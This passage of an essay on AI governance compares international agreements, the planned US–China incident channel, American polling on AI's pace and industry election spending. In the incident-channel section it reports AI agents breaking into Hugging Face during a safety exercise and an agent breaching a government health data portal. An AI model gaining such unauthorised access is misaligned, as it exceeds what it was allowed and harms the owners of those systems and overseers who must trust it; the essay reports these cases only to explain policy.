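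Kazeev and Phan therefore want all AI systems to meet a fixed minimum standard. A system should be competent and pursue its task accurately, honestly and lawfully. As long as it meets this standard, it can adapt to local language and customs, and to real differences in values, such as those between individualism and collectivism or between growth and conservation.

Leibo and colleagues would object that standards of evidence and argument also differ between cultures, so the floor reflects one tradition. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence of the floor comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part of it can be tested by something other than its popularity. For example, one can compare an AI model's claim about vaccination rates with the actual rates, whatever people believe.

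This reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness mainly as applying rules predictably and impartially, and a government can apply an unjust law predictably. They accept that if a law requires an AI system to state falsehoods, no answer can satisfy both the law and the floor, and that the developer must obey or leave the country.

The two positions are closer than they look. Leibo and colleagues also want communities to respect wider limits, and they accept widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. They see these limits as rules people have built to protect peaceful coexistence, while Kazeev and Phan want to base theirs on something independent of opinion. Two governments could sign the same list of limits while disagreeing about which account is right, as Sunstein would expect.

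Neither position determines how much work a country should preserve. An honest and accurate AI adviser could help one government protect jobs and another replace them with a guaranteed income. This looks like a legitimate difference in values by Kazeev and Phan's test, because no outside benchmark shows which government is right. If each country could carry out its own choice, the two would have little to negotiate.

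### Which effects cross borders?

Some choices work in one country whatever its neighbours do. Others fail unless foreign governments or companies cooperate.

| What a country wants | Can it do this alone? |
|---|---|
| A person must confirm an AI system's decision to dismiss someone | Mostly, because the employer and the worker are under the same law |
| A guaranteed income or guaranteed jobs | Only if it can raise the money at home |
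| Keep jobs that serve foreign customers | No, because the customers can switch to AI |
| Tax the profits of foreign AI companies | Partly, by taxing what they sell in the country |
| Slow the development of AI worldwide | No, unless it controls something other developers need |

Suppose country B has 100,000 call-centre workers, 80,000 of whom answer calls for banks in country A. B's parliament bans voice bots because its citizens want to preserve work. The ban can protect the 20,000 workers who serve customers at home, but A's banks can cancel their contracts and install the bots in A. Even if B's citizens all agree, they may be unable to protect the other 80,000 jobs.

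B might then decide to pay the 80,000 a guaranteed income. But it would lose the taxes they used to pay just when it needed the money, while the banks' savings would be booked as profit in A. A richer country could make the same choice more easily, so letting each country follow its own values does not give them all the same freedom to act on them.

The pace of AI development is even harder to leave to each country. A country that slows down bears the burden alone, while everyone shares any benefit from the extra time to adapt. Leibo and colleagues describe this free-rider problem for AI safety, where each country would like the others to take on the burden of precautions. They add that countries may never start if each fears that the rest won't join, and that even when countries share a goal as common as human survival, they still argue about which sacrifices are acceptable and who should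 make them.

Some rules can still be set locally. A can let its hospitals use AI more freely than B does, and neither country has much reason to complain. But A's banks affect B's workers directly, and B can influence the banks only through A's government or by withholding something they need, which for now includes the work of the 80,000 call-centre agents. B would do better to negotiate while the banks still depend on those agents than to wait until bots can answer every call.

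## What have governments agreed on about AI so far?

Governments have agreed on broad principles for AI and on forums for discussing it, and the United States and China have also agreed on a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Governments have not agreed on who should pay to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, or on how the countries that build it should share their profits. Several agreements mention these subjects, but none requires a government to contribute money.

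| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | Is it binding? | Jobs and the sharing of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 member states, including China | The US, which had left UNESCO | No | Retraining, a fair transition for workers, benefits open to all |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Most countries, which did not attend | No | Mentions employment as a field that uses AI |
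| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | The US, the UK, the EU and others signed | China, which did not take part in the talks | Yes, for states that ratify it | No rules on either |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and the UK | No | AI that is good for work, smaller digital divides |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | The General Assembly created both without a vote | The US later voted against the panel's membership | No | Economic effects are a topic for discussion |
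| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, the UK and China | None of the leading AI powers | No | Wider access to AI, retraining |
| US–China channel (September 2026) | The US and China | Everyone else | No | "Benefits" in general |

### Principles that leave the details open

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers work in more detail than most later agreements. It recommends that governments work with companies and unions towards a fair transition for workers at risk, offer retraining, and explore safety nets for people who cannot retrain. But commissioning a report on a basic income would be enough to count as exploring a safety net, and members apply the whole text voluntarily.

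The same recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted it, although human rights groups accuse China of mass surveillance. A government accused of this can deny that its cameras count as mass surveillance, and nobody who disagrees can take it to court.

The British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration is mainly about the danger that people will misuse the most capable AI models or lose control of them. The countries that signed it promised policies to deal with these risks, while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

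Under that clause, a country that licenses AI models before release and one that relies on companies' promises can both keep to the declaration. Governments at Bletchley agreed on a reason to act but left open what to do. This is the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, in which parties agree on what to do without settling why.

### A treaty with a choice inside it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. A state must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

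According to press reports during the negotiations, the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, while the EU wanted it to cover private companies too. The compromise, in Article 3, requires each country to apply the treaty's duties to its public authorities but lets it address the risks from private companies either by applying the same duties or "by taking other appropriate measures".

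Suppose a bank uses AI to reject job applicants. One country applies the treaty's duties to the bank, so the bank must keep records and give rejected applicants a way to complain. Another country publishes guidance for employers and relies on its existing discrimination law. Both can claim to comply with the same article, although an applicant in the second country may never learn that software rejected her. If a public hospital used the software, both countries would have to apply the treaty's duties.

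The treaty also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. These choices and exemptions probably made binding terms easier to accept. No article deals with job losses or how gains are shared.

### Why the US and the UK refused to sign in Paris

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Among other things, they agreed to encourage AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". People who want AI to preserve jobs and people who want it to free people from work could both support this, because each group thinks its own policy would change work for the better.

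The British government said it refused to sign because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The US government gave no detailed reason, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also complained about foreign governments tightening rules for American technology companies.

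Neither government objected to the words about work. Vance even promised that his administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker" path.

The United States signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty under President Joe Biden, but refused to sign the Paris summit declaration three weeks after Donald Trump took office. A country's position on AI can therefore change with its government, even if its people's values stay the same.

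### What Washington accepted in New Delhi and rejected at the UN

A year later, the Trump administration did sign the declaration of the New Delhi summit, as did the United Kingdom and China. The declaration is largely about spreading access to AI, but also covers retraining workers. Its programmes are voluntary. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. This was consistent with signing the declaration, which gave no international body any power over the United States.

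Access to AI does not bring a share of the profits. If a foreign company's voice bot replaces a country's call-centre agents, wider access may let local firms use the same bot more cheaply. That could help the local economy, but the declaration does not require anyone to pay the displaced agents.

The UN has concentrated on procedure. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI, and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and it does not deal with military AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

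The first Global Dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had arranged for it to end with a summary by the two co-chairs, so governments did not have to negotiate common rules. The co-chairs can report that some delegations want rich countries to share their computing power and others object, and every delegation can accept that as a fair account of the meeting.

### One dialogue with two names

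The US–China agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The next round was planned for November.

The White House described much the same agreement but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. It said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). However, the Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), while the American name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"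 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two names probably refer to the same thing. If officials took the word more narrowly, their dialogue might leave out most of AI's present effects on jobs, since few people would call a call-centre voice bot superintelligent. Each government can use its own name at home, and their officials can meet without settling which one is right.

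Chinese and US officials had already discussed AI before the summit. According to China's commerce ministry, cited in state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, in New York. Diplomats and security officials had led earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The officials in charge this time also negotiate tariffs, which could make it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

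### What would count as an incident?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). None of these topics is about jobs or incomes.

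Recent accidents help to explain the choice of topics. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, China might think it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a breach was not an attack.

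A phone line alone would not solve this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

That threshold could be hard to set. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a hospital's network and left without changing anything, the other government would get a call under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

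Chinese commentators have raised the same problem. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three possible topics for the November talks. The first was a common scale for grading risks, since two governments that define "major risk" differently cannot coordinate their responses. The second was which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The third was giving China a full part in discussions about AI and letting more countries be heard.

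The third topic would take the talks well beyond an emergency channel. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. The United States opposes this, so the two governments support the same dialogue but want different outcomes from it.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue would take place, and the ministry told him to ask the department responsible (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In November, the two governments confirmed that they would hold it on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That report appeared before the 27th, so it shows only that the meeting was planned. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or what they agreed.

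Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised to cooperate more on it, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough.

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording is broader and, as quoted there, does not mention the military.

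Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Each is therefore free to decide what it means for a human to take part. An officer who approves 500 targets in ten minutes, or one every 1.2 seconds, has taken part in the decision, and so has an officer who spends an hour on each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

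Agreements to hold talks are becoming common. Also in November, China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on the safety, governance and uses of AI, 聯合新聞網 reports. Like the US–China agreement, it commits the two governments to exchange views but does not specify what they should conclude.

### Calls to slow down

Some heads of AI companies want governments to go much further. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

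These companies, like countries, can more easily support a common limit than slow down alone. We can also infer little from their agreement about how much progress each would give up.

At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' report on Bessent's speech. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people need to watch. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* adds that he did not want to destroy AI's potential to bring prosperity and growth to people around the world.

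His administration does accept some checks on AI companies. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed an accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor their models' safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, wording that lets a company miss the date and still claim to have complied. The auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei proposed, but the accord's timetable does not slow AI development.

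Chinese experts also rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, in response to essays that Amodei and Altman had published on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*).

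Another speaker, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and market conditions should determine the pace of AI, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He suggested that governments treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Gong therefore disagrees with the American companies about pace, but supports the kind of reporting that an incident channel needs.

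Gong's suspicion is understandable, because a pause proposed by companies in the leading country would preserve their lead over China. It could look like containment, especially when the United States is also restricting China's access to advanced chips. But Gong and Gao were speaking as experts, and their remarks do not establish how the Chinese government sees Amodei's proposal.

In November, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

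### Values, rivalry or sovereignty?

The American refusals seem to rest mainly on sovereignty and rivalry. The US delegate objected to the UN panel because she thought the UN should not govern AI, and Trump opposed guardrails because he wanted the US to stay ahead. The administration that refused to sign the Paris statement did sign the New Delhi declaration, which shares several of its aims, including wider access to AI and help for workers. Those aims were therefore probably not the obstacle in Paris.

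The comparison suggests that Washington can accept words about sharing AI as long as no foreign body can enforce them. The comparison is imperfect, because the Paris statement also put more emphasis on sustainability and international governance, and the United States may also have wanted good relations with India.

Values still play a part. Gao ranks development above caution, and Vance was more worried about losing a new industry than about regulating it too little. Each view also depends on a forecast. Someone who shares Trump's belief that AI is almost completely good has little reason to slow it down, whatever their general attitude to risk.

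The British refusal in Paris fits none of these explanations well. The government was willing to cooperate and wanted a text with more substance on governance and security.

A government may also hide its real reasons behind the ones it states. If it fears losing its lead, it can talk about sovereignty, which sounds more principled. Nor does signing a text show that a government shares the values in it. China's support for UNESCO's words on surveillance, for example, may reveal little about its values.

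### Why incidents are easier than incomes

There is some evidence that governments agree more readily on safety incidents than on how to share the gains from AI. Even two rivals have agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, but no group of governments has agreed to compensate another country's workers.

Suppose an AI agent from country A accidentally breaks into a network in country B. If A says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that B will retaliate and start a conflict in which each country loses 100 units. If A calls to explain, the chance falls to 1 per cent, which reduces each country's expected loss by 9 units. A loses 3 units by calling, because it has to reveal a weakness in one of its models. A is still better off by 6 units, so it has a reason to call even if it doesn't care about B.

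If B instead asks A to pay people who lost their jobs to A's voice bots, A has no such reason to agree unless B can offer something in return.

In the same example, an incident channel would fail if the information were worth 12 to A, because A would then do better to stay silent. This fits Triolo's warning in VOA's report that the channel's durability will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

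But governments' willingness to agree depends less on the subject of an agreement than on whether it would require them to spend money or fall behind. Slowing down AI is also a safety measure, and governments resist it because they could lose their lead. Meanwhile, 193 states accepted UNESCO's language on retraining and safety nets, and the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Governments have agreed more widely on general statements about work and access than on any specific safety rule.

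The incident channel has not yet passed that test either. The two governments have announced that they will report incidents to each other, but they have published no definition of an incident and no penalty for failing to report one. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

The channel could still cover some economic harm. Chan would include incidents that do serious economic damage, and the investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a market crash would count. Officials in Washington and Beijing might well call each other if an AI system wiped out a country's savings in an afternoon. But if AI eliminated 100,000 jobs over five years, there would be no incident to report, because each loss would be an ordinary business decision.

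## Is value disagreement the main obstacle?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and their government has not slowed it down. If disagreement over values were the main obstacle to steering AI, policy should match public opinion where people agree, but it mostly hasn't on the pace of AI. Other explanations are that a few companies control the technology, that the industry's backers spend heavily on politics, that countries fear falling behind one another, and that people don't trust anyone to steer it.

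### A majority for slowing down

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 US adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The gap between the parties may be smaller, since a YouGov (2026) survey from around the start of June found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans held this view.

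Americans also agreed on some goals. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on either goal. But Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

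Those questions didn't cover what people would give up. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job. He and an engineer who wants to retrain truck drivers could both say that protecting workers is very important and still support different laws.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of US adults said they would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

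People who say AI is developing "too fast" can still want different things, from a month of extra testing before each release to a five-year pause. But this kind of disagreement does not explain why Congress has not passed even a mild slowdown. If people are ranked by how much they would slow AI down, and 64 per cent want at least some slowing, then the person in the middle does too. A small enough slowdown should therefore beat no slowdown in a majority vote.

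### Slower, but faster than China

The argument about the person in the middle fails if people attach a condition to slowing down, and many Americans seem to. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

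Two majorities must overlap, so at least some people hold both views, and other surveys suggest that many do. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. If both figures held for the same people, at least 52 per cent would want caution and also care about leading. This estimate is rough because the surveys used different samples and questions.

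America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people the same question twice. After considering the threat of China becoming the leader in AI, 33 per cent preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14 per cent increase, probably meaning percentage points. The reminder about China may have nudged people towards that answer, but their values can't have changed during the survey, so at least some of the conflict is within individuals.

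It need not be a contradiction, either. Someone can want both countries to slow down, with the United States still in front. Suppose a voter scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | China slows down | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | 10 | 0 |
| The US does not | 6 | 4 |

If she thinks there is a chance *p* that China will slow down whatever the United States does, she should support slowing down when:

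*10p > 6p + 4(1 − p), or p > 0.5*

A voter who most wants both countries to slow down will still vote to race if she thinks China probably won't slow down. A neighbour who scores the outcomes identically, but sees a 70 per cent chance that China will slow down, will vote to slow down. They share the same values but disagree about what China will do. Many Americans are pessimistic about this, since 74 per cent of the project's respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI.

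Some people do disagree about how much leading in AI matters. A teacher in Utah told the Associated Press she did not understand why the United States should do something just because China was doing it. When the Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 43 per cent said extremely or very important and 22 per cent said not too or not at all important. A pollster could isolate this part of the dispute by again giving everyone the same forecast, this time about what China will do.

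### Who chooses the objective?

Even voters who agreed completely might be unable to make companies act on their wishes. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, bases this conclusion on how AI systems work. Engineers build a system to score as highly as possible on one measurable objective. A system that screens job applicants, for example, might predict how much each person would add to the firm's profits and pick everyone whose contribution exceeds the wage. The applicants, the existing staff and the town may want something else, but the system optimizes only for the objective its owner chose.

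Kasy, an economist, calls data and computing power the "means of prediction" and thinks that whoever controls them chooses AI's objective. Companies usually control them at present, and he presumes that companies mainly maximise profit. If so, a manager's ethics make a difference only when acting on them is also profitable, perhaps because it avoids a lawsuit or a boycott.

He also suggests inferring who has power by working backwards from a policy to the welfare weights that would justify it. In the earlier example of two kinds of AI, the labour-complementing kind is better if workers have a weight above about 0.59. Suppose every citizen gives workers a weight between 0.6 and 0.8. They disagree about values, but they all want labour-complementing AI. If the country gets labour-replacing AI anyway and nobody compensates the workers, the outcome implies a weight below 0.59, lower than any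 citizen would choose. Control by a few owners can explain that result, but disagreement among the citizens can't.

Working backwards can mislead, though. A government might choose labour-replacing AI out of concern for workers, wrongly expecting it to raise wages, and the calculation would make the government look indifferent to them. It may also be that nobody chose the outcome, because it came from thousands of firms making separate purchases.

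Kasy proposes giving the people affected by AI systems a say over the objectives, data and computing power, in national politics and at other levels of society. This would bring back value disagreement. For example, a bank's agents and customers would have to agree on what a voice bot should maximise, and the agents might care about jobs and the customers about waiting times. Kasy accepts this, and wants people to weigh such gains and losses openly and make binding decisions. In his account, the public has to win control of these decisions before its disagreements can matter much.

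### What did the election money buy?

Technology investors spent heavily on the US congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million to promote light federal regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, funded by Amodei and other advocates of AI safety, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who favour stricter rules.

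The side with more money therefore wanted more regulation. But the side that wants less can gain more from its spending, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and then avoid a presidential veto. If a bill has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each stage, it has a 34 per cent chance of becoming law. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that chance to 49 per cent, while opponents who block the bill at one stage reduce it to zero. Opponents could therefore defeat a policy that most voters agree on.

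Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, and Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores. His defeat may have discouraged other politicians from proposing similar laws, but nobody can count how many bills it prevented, if any.

The candidates' results are poor evidence of how much influence money has. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. But many of the 48 were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Leading the Future also couldn't rely on the candidates it backed to support its funders' positions. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but ended up supporting state AI rules that the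 group's funders oppose.

Open support from the industry became a risk for candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. One exception was Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. A super PAC linked to Leading the Future put more than $4 million into her campaign, and she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

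The Democrats won the House, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than they fear pro-AI money. If the new Congress enacts binding limits on AI, industry spending was probably a weaker obstacle than it looked. If it doesn't, industry spending will be only one possible reason, since Trump could veto a bill to stay ahead of China.

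### Rivals abroad and distrust at home

Rivalry can keep two governments racing even if they have the same values, for the same reason that the voter in the example might support racing. In 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese AI firms urging them to join American companies in slowing down. None had replied by 20 September, he said in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence about what China would accept, because neither Khanna nor the firms speak for their governments.

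Rivalry with China explains much less about jobs policy. The United States could pay unemployment insurance for longer, or extend it to young people who have never found a job. Taxpayers would have to fund this, but it would not delay any AI models or give China a lead.

Distrust could hold back both kinds of policy, because people who want the same rule may not agree to let anyone write it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. Pew found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59 per cent in companies to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

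The Fox News poll shows how disagreement over who should oversee AI can split a majority. Eight in ten voters wanted caution, but 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Someone who wants her state to slow AI down might oppose a bill that gave the job to Congress, and a senator would be wrong to conclude that she opposes slowing it down. An independent regulator might attract more of these people, since majorities in 11 countries, including the United States, want one.

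Government inaction can also cause distrust. In May, two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Some of them may have been doubtful because Congress had done little so far.

### Where agreement became law

Congress has acted quickly on at least one use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the act 409 to 2. The European Union has banned AI systems that create such images, effective 2 December 2026.

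The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the 48-hour deadline, but hardly anyone defended the images themselves.

| Issue | Do people agree? | Who would bear the cost of a law? | Can one government act alone? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images without consent | Yes, about the harm | Abusers, and platforms that must remove images | Mostly | Criminal law in the US, ban in the EU |
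| Pace of AI | Most Americans want it slower, but not necessarily by how much | Leading AI companies and their investors | Only at the risk of falling behind | Little binding law |
| Protecting jobs | On the goal, but not on the remedy | Employers, taxpayers or owners of machines, depending on the remedy | Partly | Narrow laws, such as California's |
| Local data centres | In some places | Companies that want to build there | Yes | 43 US cities voted for restrictions |

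Job protection fits the claim that value disagreement is the main obstacle, since some people want to preserve work and others want income without it. The pace of AI fits badly, because a majority wants change but has achieved little. The law on intimate images fits the claim well, but it also fits the rival explanations. It placed little burden on the leading AI companies, gave China no advantage and left punishment to the courts, so wide agreement may not be why it was easy to pass.

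The restrictions on data centres are a useful comparison because they also threaten the industry's plans. A city council can pass them without 60 votes in the Senate and with little worry that its decision will give China the lead. This suggests that public concern becomes law more easily when a local authority can act alone. But residents may have been thinking about their electricity bills rather than the pace of AI, and a company that cannot build in one city can try another.

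Four issues are too few to rank five explanations, especially when the issues differ in several ways at once and most of the evidence comes from the US. Still, value disagreement cannot be the only obstacle, because agreement that AI should slow down has not been enough to slow it. The industry's money cannot be the only obstacle either, since some restrictions have passed despite the industry's opposition.

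### Is disagreement worth keeping?

Disagreement about values may also be useful. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people learn which ways of living are good partly by trying different ones. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis applied a similar idea to government in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

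AI policy could benefit in the same way. One country might guarantee jobs and another guarantee incomes, and after ten years both would know more about whether people without paid work find purpose elsewhere. The results might change the minds of people who prefer guaranteed jobs only because they fear idleness, but would not settle what a good life is.

Disagreement also makes it harder for one generation or group to make its values permanent. In the 1920s, many American school boards refused to employ married women as teachers, and the British civil service made women resign when they married. If governments had agreed to build those values into software that made every hiring decision, the mistake might have lasted much longer. People today probably hold some views that their grandchildren will find just as wrong, but can't tell which ones.

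The reply is that companies do not wait while everyone else experiments. If a parliament spends five years debating how much human work to keep, employers will have made many of the decisions before it votes. Kasy argues that an AI system always has some objective, and if the public does not choose it, the owner does. Leaving the choice to companies may not produce variety either, because a few developers supply the same models to many countries. One company's decision about how a chatbot should discuss politics or religion can take effect in all of them at once.

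How well this reply works depends on whether a choice can be reversed and whether its effects stay within one country. A country that tries a job guarantee can abolish it, and its neighbours can watch without taking part. But if one developer releases a model that others can copy, nobody can take it back, and countries that wanted to wait can no longer do so.

Some people would therefore leave most questions open and try to agree only on delaying irreversible steps. This requires less agreement than deciding how much work to preserve, but it is not neutral either. A patient who hopes faster AI will find a cure for her disease cannot undo a delay, and she may reasonably ask why the irreversible harm to her should count for less.
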